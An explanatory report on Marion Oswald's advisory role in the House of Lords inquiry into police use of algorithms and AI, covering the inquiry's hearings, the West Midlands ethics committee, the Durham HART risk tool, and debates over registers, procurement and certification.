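# Marion Oswald and the House of Lords inquiry into technology in the justice system

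## What Oswald did in the inquiry

Marion Oswald, a legal scholar at Northumbria University in Newcastle, was specialist adviser to a House of Lords inquiry into the use of algorithms and artificial intelligence (AI) by the police and other justice bodies in England and Wales. She served from July 2021 to March 2022, according to her staff profile, Northumbria University's *Professor Marion Oswald*. The Justice and Home Affairs Committee (the Lords committee) ran the inquiry and published its report, *Technology rules?*, on 30 March 2022. In a press notice, *Technology used in the justice system is outpacing scrutiny and regulation*, members described a "new Wild West" in which police forces were using AI tools without proper oversight. They wanted a mandatory register of algorithms, a national body to certify tools, and legislation.

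A specialist adviser is an outside expert who helps a committee with an inquiry. According to the House of Lords' guide for witnesses (2018), advisers give independent advice on policy and often help the chair to draft and review the report. Their advice to the committee is private. Witnesses answer members' questions in a session broadcast live online, and Parliament publishes a transcript, to which they can make minor corrections. The inquiry's evidence consists of these answers and written submissions from other people and organisations.

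Rosie Chapman advised a different Lords committee, on charities, in 2016 and 2017. *Lessons from the House of Lords Select Committee on Charities* (Chapman, 2017) lists her duties as briefing the chair and members, advising on which witnesses to call, suggesting questions for them, reading the evidence and commenting on drafts of the report. Oswald's duties were presumably similar, though there is no public record of how she divided her time or what she advised.

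Oswald was not one of the inquiry's 20 witnesses, and no written submission by her has been found. Five other researchers, including Wienroth and McCartney, submitted a *Written expert statement on new technologies and the application of law*, which appears in Northumbria's records.

### The Lords committee and its subject

Baroness Hamwee, the Liberal Democrat peer who chaired the Lords committee, told the House in November 2022 that the committee had been set up in April 2021 and that *Technology rules?* was its first formal report (Hansard, *Technology Rules*, 2022). Its remit extended beyond technology to criminal and civil justice, migration and asylum.

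For this inquiry, the Justice and Home Affairs Committee asked about advanced algorithmic tools used in any activity meant to "discover, deter, rehabilitate, or punish people who breach the law" (*Call for evidence launched on new technologies in law enforcement*, 2021). *New technologies in law enforcement* (2021), a summary of the call by the technology law body SCL, adds that the definition also covered predicting and preventing future offences. The committee wanted to know when such tools are acceptable, whether their results are reliable, how well police officers, judges and the public understand them, and who should answer for their use.

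An algorithmic tool, in this setting, is software that analyses data to produce a match, score, forecast or other output that someone then uses in a justice decision. Facial recognition is a familiar example. Another was under discussion in Birmingham as the inquiry was starting. The data laboratory of West Midlands Police had built a model to forecast where knife crime would concentrate over the next four weeks. The laboratory meant it for Project Guardian, a violence-prevention project, and for the local violence reduction unit, and expected them to use it largely in work with schools. People would use the forecast to choose where to go and what to do there. According to the minutes, the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee* (2021), the independent advisers who reviewed the model found it hard to judge its ethics without knowing how the police and their partners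 would act on it.

Policing in England and Wales is split among 43 local forces, and in most areas an elected police and crime commissioner holds the force to account. Each force can commission its own software or buy it from a company. The Home Office, the government department in charge of policing policy, influences forces mainly through law, guidance and money. When members questioned the policing minister, Kit Malthouse, in January 2022, he called funding a "lever", according to the UK Parliament transcript. He gave the example of the National Data Analytics Solution, a project based in West Midlands Police that exists because central government paid to explore the technology.

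A police laboratory built the knife-crime model, the Home Office funded the project that was to use it, and the West Midlands ethics committee reviewed it. Marion Oswald chaired the committee, which was set up in 2019 and advised both the commissioner and the chief constable.

### From the first hearing to the report

Some of the inquiry's direction was already settled when Oswald joined in the summer of 2021, so she cannot be credited with all of it.

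Members decided on the subject in May. At their first public hearing, on 22 June, Hamwee told the three academic witnesses that the Lords committee was still "scoping" the inquiry. The notice for that session, the Justice and Home Affairs Committee's *Committee discusses new technologies for law enforcement with experts* (2021), already listed ethical challenges, legal frameworks, public trust, and monitoring and oversight as topics, all of which also appear in the final report.

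Oswald's name came up that morning too. Hamwee asked what the police were using, and Carole McCartney, a Northumbria law professor, replied that she doubted anyone could give a full answer. She then mentioned a survey by "Babuta and Oswald" as one of the few pieces of research available, according to the transcript, the Justice and Home Affairs Committee's *New technologies and the application of the law* (2021). Oswald had carried out this survey of police forces with the researcher Alexander Babuta and published it in 2020. Her appointment began ten days after the session, on 2 July, according to *House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee*, an entry in Northumbria University's research database.

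On 13 July the Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee met in private to see demonstrations from West Midlands Police. Its notice, *Members of West Midlands Police to demonstrate new technologies to Committee* (2021), announced a series of presentations on the National Data Analytics Solution. In an account published the same day, the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner (2021) presented the session as being as much about ethical scrutiny as about software, and mentioned plans for a national "Ethics Institute" in collaboration with other forces. On 21 July Oswald chaired an online meeting of the West Midlands ethics committee that two observers from the House of Lords joined. The observers heard the discussion of the knife-crime model and then had a private session to ask their own questions.

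The call for evidence went out the next day, 22 July, with a deadline of 5 September. Oswald had then been in post for almost three weeks, so she could have helped word it. Unlike the June list of topics, it included questions about how justice bodies buy these technologies and whether the public can find out, which are relevant to her research. She may have suggested them, but they may equally have come from a member, the staff or something a witness had said. The question about reliability, for instance, can be traced to Lord Ricketts, who had asked the June witnesses directly whether the technologies work.

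The members sent the call for evidence to more than 300 people and organisations and received 55 written submissions. They heard 20 witnesses at seven hearings, going by the number of transcripts on the UK Parliament's *Oral evidence transcripts* page. Most witnesses at the early hearings were academics. After the June session, the members heard on 20 July from a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, and the head of computer science at Oxford. The Justice and Home Affairs Committee's *Lords to discuss new technologies for law enforcement with experts* (2021) announced that hearing. In September, experts in the United States, New Zealand and Belgium described practice abroad, and Computer Weekly's *Law enforcement* covered their evidence.

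The autumn hearings focused more on people who use the tools and people who campaign against them. According to the Justice and Home Affairs Committee's *Lords Committee questions experts on tools currently in use* (2021), the directors of the Prison Reform Trust and of the privacy group Big Brother Watch appeared on 12 October with a Birmingham law professor. The committee's *Upcoming events* page, which also keeps past ones, lists nine witnesses for the last three hearings. They included a former deputy chief constable, the founder of a software company, two police and crime commissioners, the chief scientific officer for policing and, on 12 January 2022, Malthouse with a Home Office official. The report followed eleven weeks later.

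### Her other posts, and the thanks she received

Oswald was an associate professor at Northumbria Law School during the inquiry. She had earlier practised as a lawyer in government and technology companies. In September 2021, two months into her job as adviser, she also joined the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government expert body on the trustworthy use of data and AI.

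Near the start of its report, in *The inquiry and the Committee's work*, the Lords committee wrote that Oswald had been "of immense assistance" and that its members were "extremely grateful to her for her expertise and advice". They also thanked the members of the West Midlands ethics committee, and Tom McNeil of the commissioner's office, who had arranged for them to attend one of its meetings and had briefed them privately on its work. Later in the report, they urged the Government to continue work on a national data ethics body inspired by the West Midlands model.

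The Lords committee's adviser therefore chaired a body that the committee praised. Both posts were public. The commissioner's minutes name Oswald as chair, and she disclosed both roles in the author's note to an article she published in June 2022, where she wrote that she spoke from an "albeit privileged position" of having seen the issues in detail. Parliament's guide describes specialist advisers as experts in the field of the inquiry. Few people in Britain had practical experience of reviewing police algorithms in 2021, so some overlap was likely whoever took the job. Even so, her opinion of the West Midlands model is that of someone who ran it.

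### Where her views are on record

Oswald's advice is private, so her opinions have to come from what she published. The most useful material is her research from before July 2021, including the survey with Babuta, because she wrote it when there was no Lords report to respond to. The other main source is her June 2022 article, *Lord Geidt and the Wild West of policing technology governance*, which first appeared on the website of the Information Law and Policy Centre.

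In the article, Oswald used Lord Geidt's recent resignation as the Prime Minister's adviser on ministerial standards, a post with no basis in statute, to show how fragile such oversight can be. She then discussed a government document published the same week, the response to "Data: a new direction", a consultation on reforming data protection law that was separate from the Lords inquiry. In that response, the Government said it would work with policing bodies on guidance such as new codes of conduct. Oswald asked who would develop, oversee and enforce those codes, and presented the Lords committee's recommendations as a stronger alternative. The article does not discuss the Government's reply to the Lords report, *Technology rules?*. That reply is dated 23 June 2022 in the list of publications for the Justice and Home Affairs Committee's inquiry, *New technologies and the application of the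 law*.

Oswald wrote the article about three months after the report, so it is good evidence that she supported the recommendations once they were public, but weak evidence that she had proposed any of them. Her earlier research is better evidence of whether she proposed them, because any argument she published before the inquiry began did not come from the Lords committee.

Even then, a match between her research and a recommendation does not show how the idea got into the report. Under the House of Lords' *Companion to the Standing Orders and Guide to the Proceedings* (2022), the chair drafts a committee's report and a majority of members agree the final text. Advisers have no vote. The members would also have known without an adviser that police technology raises questions of rights, since they included a former Home Secretary, Lord Blunkett, a retired Court of Appeal judge, Baroness Hallett,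 and a former director of the civil liberties group Liberty, Baroness Chakrabarti.

An adviser's influence is even harder to trace because, as Chapman writes, a committee can refer only to things it has received as evidence. An adviser with a good idea would need a witness or a submission to supply it, perhaps in answer to a question she had suggested, and the report's footnote would then name the witness. The finished text would look much the same whether her influence was considerable or slight.

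Members could have taken the idea of a national ethics body, for example, from several sources. Oswald favoured one and had months to argue for it. The West Midlands commissioner's office was already promoting its Ethics Institute on the day of the July briefing, and eight days later the newly elected commissioner spoke in favour of a national model at the meeting the Lords observers attended.

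## Who knows which tools the police use, and who checks them

None of the three academics at the inquiry's first hearing could say what the police were using. McCartney knew only "snippets", such as facial recognition and London's Gangs Matrix, a police database of suspected gang members. Hamwee told her this was why the inquiry had started. Sylvie Delacroix, a law professor at Birmingham, thought that in 2004 or 2005 forces had begun using software to predict burglaries, and said many local projects had gone ahead without a national debate. Charles Raab of Edinburgh University listed drones, phone searches and crime mapping, but he too said a comprehensive answer was very hard to get, according to the transcript from the Justice and Home Affairs Committee.

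A list of police tools would have solved only part of the problem. Someone would still have to ask whether a force should use a model to forecast violence, and the Lords committee found that nobody was clearly responsible for doing so. Reviewers also need a way to find out about projects that the police choose not to show them. Oswald had worked on both problems before she became the inquiry's adviser.

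### The missing list

McCartney was referring to research that Babuta and Oswald did for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, whose advisory board Oswald later joined, had commissioned it nine months before publication, according to the Centre's *What next for police technology and ethics* (2020).

McCartney called RUSI's *Data Analytics and Algorithms in Policing in England and Wales* a survey, but it relied more on interviews, focus groups and roundtable discussions than on a count of tools. The 69 participants included senior police officers, officials, academics, lawyers, regulators and campaigners. Babuta and Oswald asked about advanced algorithms that help the police draw insights from data, make operational decisions or predict events. They left out facial recognition, DNA and fingerprint matching,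 covert surveillance and the software that extracts data from phones. The study, one of the few that McCartney could name, therefore covered only part of what the members wanted to know.

Participants from across law enforcement were worried about the lack of official national guidance on algorithms and wanted the gap filled urgently. Babuta and Oswald proposed a framework of general principles, with standard steps for testing a tool and checking it against the law, rather than detailed rules for each technology. A review of bias had prompted their research, but they found too little evidence to say how often bias occurs in English and Welsh police algorithms or whether it leads to unlawful discrimination, as Police Professional's *'Ethical oversight needed' for police data analytics* reported. Without a list of the tools in use, these questions are harder to answer, because researchers cannot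 test a tool for bias if they do not know it exists.

Little had changed by the time the Lords committee reported. *Transparency, Governance and Regulation of Algorithmic Tools* (2022), a case study of British criminal justice, notes that some tools had become known through academic work, charities' reports and freedom of information requests, but "significant opacity" remained about the rest.

Police forces had no systematic duty to disclose which tools they used, according to SCL's *Justice and Home Affairs Committee publishes report on new technologies*. The Lords committee proposed a register that would build on the algorithmic transparency standard, a Government scheme for publishing details of the algorithmic tools used in the public sector. Participation was then voluntary. Members wanted to make it compulsory, with entries for every advanced algorithm that has direct or indirect implications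 for individuals when justice bodies apply the law, and penalties for missing entries. Without a register, according to UK Parliament's *Police use of advanced technologies must not undermine human rights*, it is virtually impossible for journalists, researchers, Parliament or the people affected to find out where an algorithm is in use and challenge it.

The Lords committee was more tentative about a duty of candour, which in the health service is an obligation to be open with patients when care goes wrong. It urged the Government to consider what level of candour would be appropriate for the police, but did not draft a duty itself. Such a duty could cover problems that a register entry might miss, such as a tool that performs worse in use than it did in testing.

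The Government refused to make transparency rules compulsory. Lord Sharpe of Epsom, the Home Office minister who replied to the November 2022 debate, said transparency was "not optional" and that several forces were exploring how the standard might work for them. But he argued that fixed rules for so many technologies could restrict what the public was eventually told and turn openness into a "tick-box exercise", according to Hansard.

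He had a point about forms, because a force could complete every field in a register without telling the public anything useful, and a force that now explains its work at length might decide that completing the form was enough. But a minimum requirement does not stop forces from publishing more, and his objection does not address forces that publish nothing. Baroness Sanderson, a Conservative member of the Lords committee, said in the same debate that without a central register nobody could know "who is using what, how and to whom".

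Three years later, researchers were still compiling a list by hand. In *Mapping the Probabilistic AI Ecosystem in Criminal Justice in England and Wales* (2025), Taka, Sevegnani and five colleagues, including Oswald, identified 58 tools that justice bodies had deployed, tried out or begun to experiment with. They searched the websites of police bodies, companies and universities, then interviewed 16 people to check and extend what they found. Nine were police officers, from seven forces. Other people they approached refused or did not reply, and a couple withdrew.

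The map covers only tools that learn from data, but it includes facial recognition, which the 2020 study left out, so comparing the two cannot show how use has grown. A third of the tools were in regular use and 38% had been through trials. The researchers could not establish how far another 16% had progressed. Companies had developed 57% of the tools. Interviewees were especially interested in using large language models, the technology behind chatbots, for jobs such as drafting witness statements and summarising documents.

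Most of the tools belong to the early stages of a case. Taka and colleagues placed 44 in community policing and the management of known offenders, 43 in investigation and 37 in intelligence, counting many of them more than once. They found two at the charging stage, one at trial and none in sentencing. They suggest that justice bodies may be more cautious as a case nears a decision about someone's guilt or punishment. That is plausible, but they spoke to nine police officers and only two legal practitioners, so they were more likely to hear about police tools.

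The researchers plan to put the map online and invite corrections. McCartney could have used such a map in 2021, but it depends on people agreeing to talk, and no force has to tell the researchers when it starts or stops using a tool. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who supported the Lords committee in the 2022 debate, has tried to create a general legal duty. His private member's bill, introduced in the 2024–26 session, would require public authorities to assess the impact of their algorithmic systems and adopt transparency standards, according to UK Parliament's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill*.

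### Thirty bodies and programmes

Hamwee told the House that her committee's report lists 30 bodies and programmes with an interest in police technology, which made for "very complicated governance" and left people unsure where to look for guidance. *A three-pillar approach to achieving trustworthy and accountable use of AI* (Oswald, 2022) quotes a similar complaint from a police practitioner, who told Oswald in 2020 that the field was "very confused" and had "no single regulatory voice".

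Sharpe defended the system by describing the bodies that people can turn to. Someone who thinks the police have used a technology without good reason can raise it with the police inspectorate. If the problem is how an officer behaved, they may be able to go to the police complaints body. The Equality and Human Rights Commission deals with unequal treatment, and the Information Commissioner's Office with personal data. A woman whom officers stop because of a false facial recognition match might have reason to approach all four. She would have to know that software had prompted the stop, and the force would already be using that software by the time she complained.

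The courts have the same limitation, because they rule on the cases that people bring. Hamwee said that bringing a case takes determination, emotional energy and money. A judgment on one case also cannot replace a systematic evaluation. The inspectorate can look at a subject across many forces, but Sharpe said only that technology "could merit specific analysis", which suggests that no such review was under way. He accepted that there was a risk of overlap and confusion, and pointed to a bill that would simplify the oversight of biometrics and surveillance cameras. Clement-Jones objected that the bill would do this by abolishing the Surveillance Camera Commissioner.

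Sharpe considered Parliament the ultimate check. Baroness Primarolo, a Labour member of the Lords committee, had already asked how Parliament could do that job "without the information in the first place". The Lords committee wanted one national body to take charge, and ethics committees closer to the police to examine individual projects. Birmingham already had an ethics committee of this kind.

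### How a project passes through the West Midlands ethics committee

The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *West Midlands Police's Ethics Committee Terms of Reference* (2019) sets out the procedure. A project starts in the force's data laboratory, where staff see what data they have, work out a proposal and take it through the force's own legal and data protection checks. The proposal then goes to the force's executive team, which ultimately means the chief constable. If the team approves it, it goes to the ethics committee.

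As an exception, the chief constable may withhold a project that concerns national security, extremely serious crime or a matter of great urgency. This should happen only in very exceptional circumstances, and the chief constable must tell the commissioner why.

Members usually receive their papers, mainly the laboratory's own proposal, a week before the meeting. According to Oswald's 2022 paper, the laboratory's staff also answer questions from Algo-care, a checklist she developed with the legal scholar Jamie Grace and others. The questions cover matters such as a tool's accuracy and whether anyone could challenge its results. At the meeting, staff present the project, take questions and leave the room. At least five members must be present, including a data scientist and someone with human rights expertise.

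The members then try to agree on written advice, and anyone who disagrees can have their dissent recorded. They can advise approval, approval with minor or major changes, or rejection, or they can ask for more information. If the project goes ahead, it should come back to them when the force proposes to act on the findings, and again when there are results to judge.

The chief constable makes the decision. The commissioner must also consent if the project is not "purely operational", and the two of them agree beforehand whether it is. Both must consider the advice, but neither has to follow it. If they reject it, they normally give the members their reasons. The papers, minutes and advice go on the commissioner's website unless the chief constable and commissioner decide that something must stay confidential.

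For example, members reviewed a model called Most Serious Violence by agreement, outside their normal remit, because it came from the National Data Analytics Solution. In July 2020 they advised against going ahead. Drawing on the published minutes and the project team's own paper, Oswald gives two main reasons. The model's precision, the share of its positive predictions that prove correct, was 38% at best, so at least 62 of every 100 positive predictions would have been wrong. There were also too few safeguards against coercive police action based on a prediction. That version of the model did not go ahead.

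This was a good result, but not a very demanding test of advice without legal force, because a police force would have struggled to defend a model that was wrong more often than right. Members would find it harder to stop a model they thought unfair if it worked well and senior officers wanted it.

The case also shows that one local committee can do little for the rest of the country. When Oswald wrote her paper, Thames Valley Police was evaluating OxRec, an Oxford University model that estimates a person's risk of violent reoffending. Its stated precision was between 21% and 37%, no better than that of the model the West Midlands members had turned down. Testing OxRec is different from acting on its results, but the West Midlands members had no say in whether Thames Valley did either.

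### Oswald's case for the model, and its weak points

Members reviewed 18 projects between April 2019 and September 2020. Oswald coded the themes of their discussions from the published minutes and found that they spent much of their time on how officers would use the results. One project examined why so few reported rapes lead to a charge. Members worried that the findings might encourage the force to concentrate on cases it was likely to win, and asked for an assurance that the force would not use the findings to avoid difficult investigations.

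Her argument for the model starts from discussions like this one. Data scientists can measure how often a forecast is right, but how much error is tolerable depends on what the forecast is used for, because a mistaken offer of support and a mistaken police visit do different amounts of harm. Lawyers, data scientists and people who know the community therefore need to look at a project together.

She also argues that these discussions go beyond general ethics, because they raise the same questions as the human rights test of necessity and proportionality. When a measure intrudes on a right, courts ask whether its aim is legitimate and important enough, whether the measure serves that aim, whether something less intrusive would do, and whether the balance between the individual and the community is fair. She says the members regularly asked how a model would help with the problem and how it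 compared with existing methods.

The "three pillars" of the paper's title are law, with guidance that applies it to policing; scientific and ethical standards; and skilled people who accept responsibility for what they do. Independent oversight supports all three, and Oswald wants it to be continuous because the benefits and harms of a new tool may not be clear at the start. She and Grace call this "experimental proportionality". A public body may try an unproven tool if it has a plausible link to a legitimate aim and does not interfere excessively with rights, provided that someone independent keeps checking. This gives the police more freedom than a ban would, but it works only if the checks happen. Oswald admitted that members had not yet been able to follow a tool into live use.

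Oswald described several weaknesses in the West Midlands ethics committee. It has no statutory role and "no independent existence". It cannot demand information, commission research, open an investigation or insist that anyone follow its advice, and it cannot audit whether the force has followed it. It considers projects one at a time, so it may miss their combined effect. Its members are unpaid volunteers, and Oswald expected other regions to struggle to recruit people with the same range of skills. She called the committee's existence "precarious" because a change in politics or funding could end it.

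Oswald acknowledges that critics could think her, as chair, too close to the work, and says she relied on published papers and peer review to keep some distance. Outsiders have reason to want stronger safeguards. A larger team returned to the subject in *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing* (Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2024), but Oswald led that study too, and Paterson-Young had been a member of the body she chaired.

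In June 2023 Oswald and 11 other members of the West Midlands Police Data Ethics Committee proposed their approach as a model for a national review structure. Their letter, *'A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation': Response to Consultation* (2023), replied to a Government consultation and listed minimum conditions, several of which address the faults that Oswald had identified. Reviewers would follow each project throughout its life, with proper resources and support from senior leaders, and the organisation concerned would commit to answering their recommendations. An inventory would record every project reviewed and its outcome, which would partly supply the list that the Lords inquiry could not find.

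The letter does not include legal powers among those minimum conditions. A year earlier, Oswald had quoted the Lords committee's view that a national ethics body would need "independence, resources, and statutory underpinning". By June 2023 the Government had already rejected a statutory body, so the members may have asked for what they thought ministers would accept.

### Whether ethics committees need a basis in law

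The Lords committee wanted local or regional specialist ethics committees to have a statutory basis. Sanderson argued that this would involve communities more closely and help create a culture of accountability in the police. Sharpe replied that a statutory ethics panel might reduce democratic oversight, because its powers "could override local decision-making, local accountability and locally elected officials". The Government preferred to support non-statutory models.

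His objection is a good one against a committee with a veto, because voters cannot remove a volunteer data scientist as they can a police and crime commissioner. But a committee could have a basis in law without having a veto. Parliament could require forces to refer projects to it, give its members a right to information and oblige the chief constable to answer their advice in public, while leaving the final decision where it is now.

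The elected official does not always make the decision that Sharpe wanted to protect. In the West Midlands, the chief constable alone decides on purely operational projects, and Sharpe told the House that the choice of technology is a "highly operational" one for the police. If that is right, a stronger committee would more often constrain an appointed chief constable than an elected commissioner, and the commissioner could use its published advice to hold the chief constable to account. Lord Hunt of Wirral, a Conservative member of the Lords committee, doubted that commissioners could do this unaided. He thought they lacked the expertise and, given the low turnout at some of their elections, the authority.

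An Act could guarantee that a committee exists, but not that its members are competent, and a reluctant force could treat compulsory meetings as a formality. In their 2020 study, Babuta and Oswald had warned that specialist committees might cost too much for individual forces. They suggested that forces and commissioners consider regional committees, with consistent terms of reference and rules on transparency. Regional committees would also spread scarce expertise further than 43 separate ones could, though they would be more remote from the neighbourhoods where the police use the tools.

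Under the voluntary system the Government chose, a force gets this kind of scrutiny only if its leaders want it, and the forces that would benefit most may well be the least likely to ask for it. Hamwee told the House in 2022 that few other forces had anything like the West Midlands ethics committee.

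## Buying police technology and testing whether it works

A force with no ethics committee can buy whatever software it likes, and nobody outside the force has to confirm that the product works. David Lewis, a former deputy chief constable of Dorset, told the Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee in October 2021 how a careful force would buy technology. It would first settle exactly what it needs, then bring in independent advisers and ask whether the purchase is in the public interest. It would split the contract into stages of three to six months, test what the supplier delivers, keep control of the payments and reserve the right to pull out.

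Lewis thought purchases made through the proper channels mostly followed the rules, but he knew of contracts that had grown out of personal relationships. Suppliers had also tried to sell him "vapourware", products that did not yet exist and for which they could show only a few screen images.

Some suppliers offer a free trial instead. Elizabeth Joh, one of the inquiry's overseas witnesses, warned that opting out could be costly for the police by the end of the trial. "No free offer is ever truly free", she said, as quoted in *The inquiry and the Committee's work*. When Lord Blunkett raised the American experience in November, Alun Michael, the police and crime commissioner for South Wales, hesitated to say it could never happen in Britain. He relied on forces and commissioners to challenge each other if someone got too close to a supplier.

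### Claims that buyers cannot check

Liam Owens runs Semantics 21, a company that makes software for finding images of child sexual abuse. He told the members that competitors claimed to detect such images with 97% accuracy, which he considered impossible with the data available. He said the figure might come from a controlled test on 100 people, and that the marketing staff who quoted it did not understand it. Owens had a commercial reason to criticise his rivals, but the security company NCC Group also found that sellers' claims about machine learning products were often unproven or not independently verified. Baroness Sanderson quoted NCC Group in the 2022 debate, according to Hansard.

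A 97% accuracy figure can mislead a buyer even when it is true. Suppose a seized computer holds 10,000 images, of which 100 are illegal, and the software is right 97% of the time about both kinds. It will find 97 of the illegal images but also flag 297 harmless ones, so about three-quarters of the images it flags will be harmless. That may be acceptable if an officer checks them all and finds a victim sooner, but a flag alone would be a poor basis for an arrest.

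Predictions about people are also hard to test, according to Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute. If a tool advises against releasing someone and the authorities detain them, nobody can find out what that person would have done if released. The records used to check the tool also reflect earlier decisions about whom to stop, charge and imprison. Wachter advised forces to make suppliers prove their claims before buying from them: "Show me the work." A force that lacked the staff to check could ask researchers with no stake in the result.

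Many forces lack them. Darryl Preston, the Cambridgeshire commissioner, admitted that policing had "not always been the most intelligent customer", according to the Justice and Home Affairs Committee. Wachter thought the official guidelines on buying AI were good but too general. They advised buyers to set an objective and think about data protection and equality, but did not explain what a purchasing officer should "do differently on Monday".

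Commercial confidentiality can prevent even a well-informed buyer from testing a product. South Wales Police used facial recognition software from the Japanese company NEC, which would not disclose the details needed to test it. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that NEC's secrecy might be understandable but left the force unable to carry out its own legal duty to consider discrimination, a duty it could not pass to its supplier. Computer Weekly's *AI researcher says police tech suppliers are hostile to transparency* quotes the ruling.

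The witnesses had fairly similar views on secrecy. Owens was willing to explain how his algorithms worked, up to the point where a competitor could copy them. Lewis would refuse to buy any "black box" that the force could not understand, and proposed that vetted outsiders examine whatever had to stay secret. Wachter likewise thought that the right people needed enough information, but that not everyone needed all of it. A force could require such access in its contract, though a supplier with few competitors might refuse to sign.

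Baroness Hamwee told the House that the members had tried to see a standard contract but that confidentiality had prevented them. She wanted to know who owned the data that a force puts into a product and the results that come out. She called this "a big question" and did not answer it. If the supplier owns them, a force could find it expensive to change products, and the company might be able to use police records to improve software that it sells elsewhere.

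More money and better contracts would not remove every doubt about whether a tool works. Paul Taylor, the police chief scientific adviser, told the members in November 2021 that policing did not have the resources to test new tools in every combination of circumstances. If he made companies do all that testing, some products might no longer be worth developing. Chief constables therefore made their decisions "only partially informed".

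### What the Durham tool got wrong

Oswald had already studied a tool that involved no sales pitch and few trade secrets. Durham Constabulary developed its Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) with Geoffrey Barnes, a Cambridge criminologist. Oswald, Jamie Grace, Sheena Urwin and Barnes described it in a 2018 paper, *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models*. Urwin worked for the force, so she and Barnes were writing about their own project.

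HART sorted people in police custody into three groups. It forecast that the high-risk group would commit a serious offence within two years, the moderate-risk group would commit only a less serious one, and the low-risk group would not offend. The forecast was meant to help custody officers choose people for Checkpoint, a programme intended for the moderate-risk group. Checkpoint allowed some offenders to avoid prosecution if they dealt with problems such as addiction.

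The model consisted of 509 decision trees. Each tree used a series of questions about things such as the person's age and criminal history, and ended with a vote for one of the three groups. The group with the most votes became the forecast. Barnes had built the trees from about 104,000 custody records, for which the force already knew what had happened over the next two years.

In its first test on later cases, HART put about 63% of people in the right group. That is better than picking one of the three groups at random, but more than a third of the forecasts were still wrong. The paper divides the errors into two kinds. A "dangerous" error underestimates the risk, as when the model forecasts a low risk and the person goes on to commit a serious offence. A "cautious" error overestimates the risk, which could keep someone off Checkpoint and lead to a prosecution they might have avoided.

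The developers treated dangerous errors as worse than cautious ones and tuned the model to make fewer of them, which meant it made more cautious errors. Another force could have tuned the same model differently. The choice depends on how many people should lose a chance of avoiding prosecution to prevent one serious crime. That is a question about fairness and public safety, and a single accuracy figure does not show how the developers answered it.

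The figure also depends on which offences the police know about. At the inquiry's first hearing, Sylvie Delacroix explained that predictive tools often use arrests as a substitute for crimes, because most crimes never lead to an arrest. HART learned from Durham's own records, so it had the same limitation. If someone forecast as low risk offended without the force finding out, the forecast would be counted as correct.

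### When is a police trial an experiment?

HART's benefits were uncertain when Durham began to use it, which made the ordinary test of proportionality hard to apply, because a court cannot easily weigh an intrusion against a benefit that nobody has measured. The 2018 paper proposed "experimental" proportionality, the idea behind Oswald's later case for continuous oversight. A force could try an unproven tool, but only for a limited time and under controls, and would then have to report its results so that someone could judge the balance again on better evidence. The four authors did not want to allow this for every decision, because they thought some decisions affect people too seriously for an emerging technology to influence them at all.

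The argument works only if the trial produces evidence, and Carole McCartney doubted that police trials do. She told the Justice and Home Affairs Committee in June 2021 that South Wales Police had put facial recognition "out into the wild" and monitored it. "That is not how scientific trials work", she said, according to the committee's transcript. McCartney was not discussing Oswald's paper, but her objection applies to its central idea, because a force that calls ordinary use a trial gets the freedom of an experiment without having to learn anything from it.

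Lord Sharpe defended facial recognition in the 2022 debate by saying that trials of live facial recognition had led to 70 arrests. Nobody can tell from that number whether the technology was worth using without also knowing how many arrests the same officers would have made by other means and how many people they stopped by mistake. He also said that searching stored images had cut the time needed to identify someone from 14 days to hours. This is better evidence because it compares the tool with the method it replaced, though it covers only speed.

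Testing HART's old forecasts against known outcomes was a sensible first step, but it could not show whether custody officers made better decisions with the forecast than without it. Durham could have tested this by showing officers the forecast in a random selection of similar cases, then comparing those cases with the rest on reoffending and the number of people sent to Checkpoint. It would also have needed to decide beforehand what result would count as failure. Taylor supported part of this approach, telling the members that researchers should register their analyses in advance. David Tucker of the College of Policing, the professional body for the police in England and Wales, wanted forces to record a clear starting point whenever they could not test a tool before using it.

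They would also need to agree on what success means. Horizon (2021), a digital research institute at the University of Nottingham, argued that saving money could be an additional reason to adopt a technology, but only if it improved public safety without harming people's rights. McCartney went further and said that society might not want a tool even if it worked.

Her objection is a good reason to tighten experimental proportionality but not to abandon it, because a ban on every unproven tool would also prevent the trials that might show one works. Someone in a police cell or walking past a camera usually cannot refuse to take part, as a patient usually can in a medical trial, so it is reasonable to ask more of the police: a published plan, an end date, and an evaluator who does not work for the force or the supplier. McCartney and Oswald have since worked together, and with colleagues they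 signed *Government consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement*, a February 2026 response to the Home Office on biometrics.

### The Lords committee's answer: test once, then choose

The members concluded in their report that individual forces had neither the money nor the expertise to evaluate these products systematically. They proposed that an independent national body take over much of the work, setting minimum scientific standards and testing each tool against them. No force could use a new tool until the body had certified it, and after a transition period the rule would also cover tools already in use, according to SCL.

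Forces could still choose whichever "kitemarked" products suited local needs, as UKAuthority's *Lords committee calls for better oversight of AI in justice system* put it, and would have better guidelines to help them. The kitemark is a British quality mark for goods such as crash helmets. Even for certified products, Hamwee told the House, the police would still have to assess the necessity and proportionality of each deployment. The members also wanted a new impact assessment whenever a force used a tool in a new context or for a new purpose.

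HART shows why both steps would be needed. A national body could have checked the 63% figure, published the numbers of dangerous and cautious errors and seen whether they differed between ethnic groups. Durham would still have had to justify using the forecasts to decide who could join Checkpoint. Another force that wanted to use the forecasts to decide whom to watch would have needed a separate justification, even with the same software.

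In her June 2022 summary of the national body's functions, Oswald included certification before purchase but gave more space to independent scrutiny like that in the West Midlands.

### Could companies game a certificate?

The Government rejected the proposal. In its written response, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Government rejects Lords police tech inquiry recommendations*, it accepted that certification can work in some contexts but warned that it can "create false confidence and be prohibitively costly". Sharpe added in the debate that "bad actors" could easily game standards if ministers imposed them before the sector had agreed on what it needed. He did not want forces to rely on a certificate instead of taking responsibility themselves, because whether a use is proportionate depends on the circumstances of each case.

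The members agreed with that last point, which is why they kept the separate test for each deployment. Forces were also already at risk of false confidence without a certificate, because a busy purchasing officer may have only the supplier's own figure to rely on, and a supplier can game its own test more easily than someone else's.

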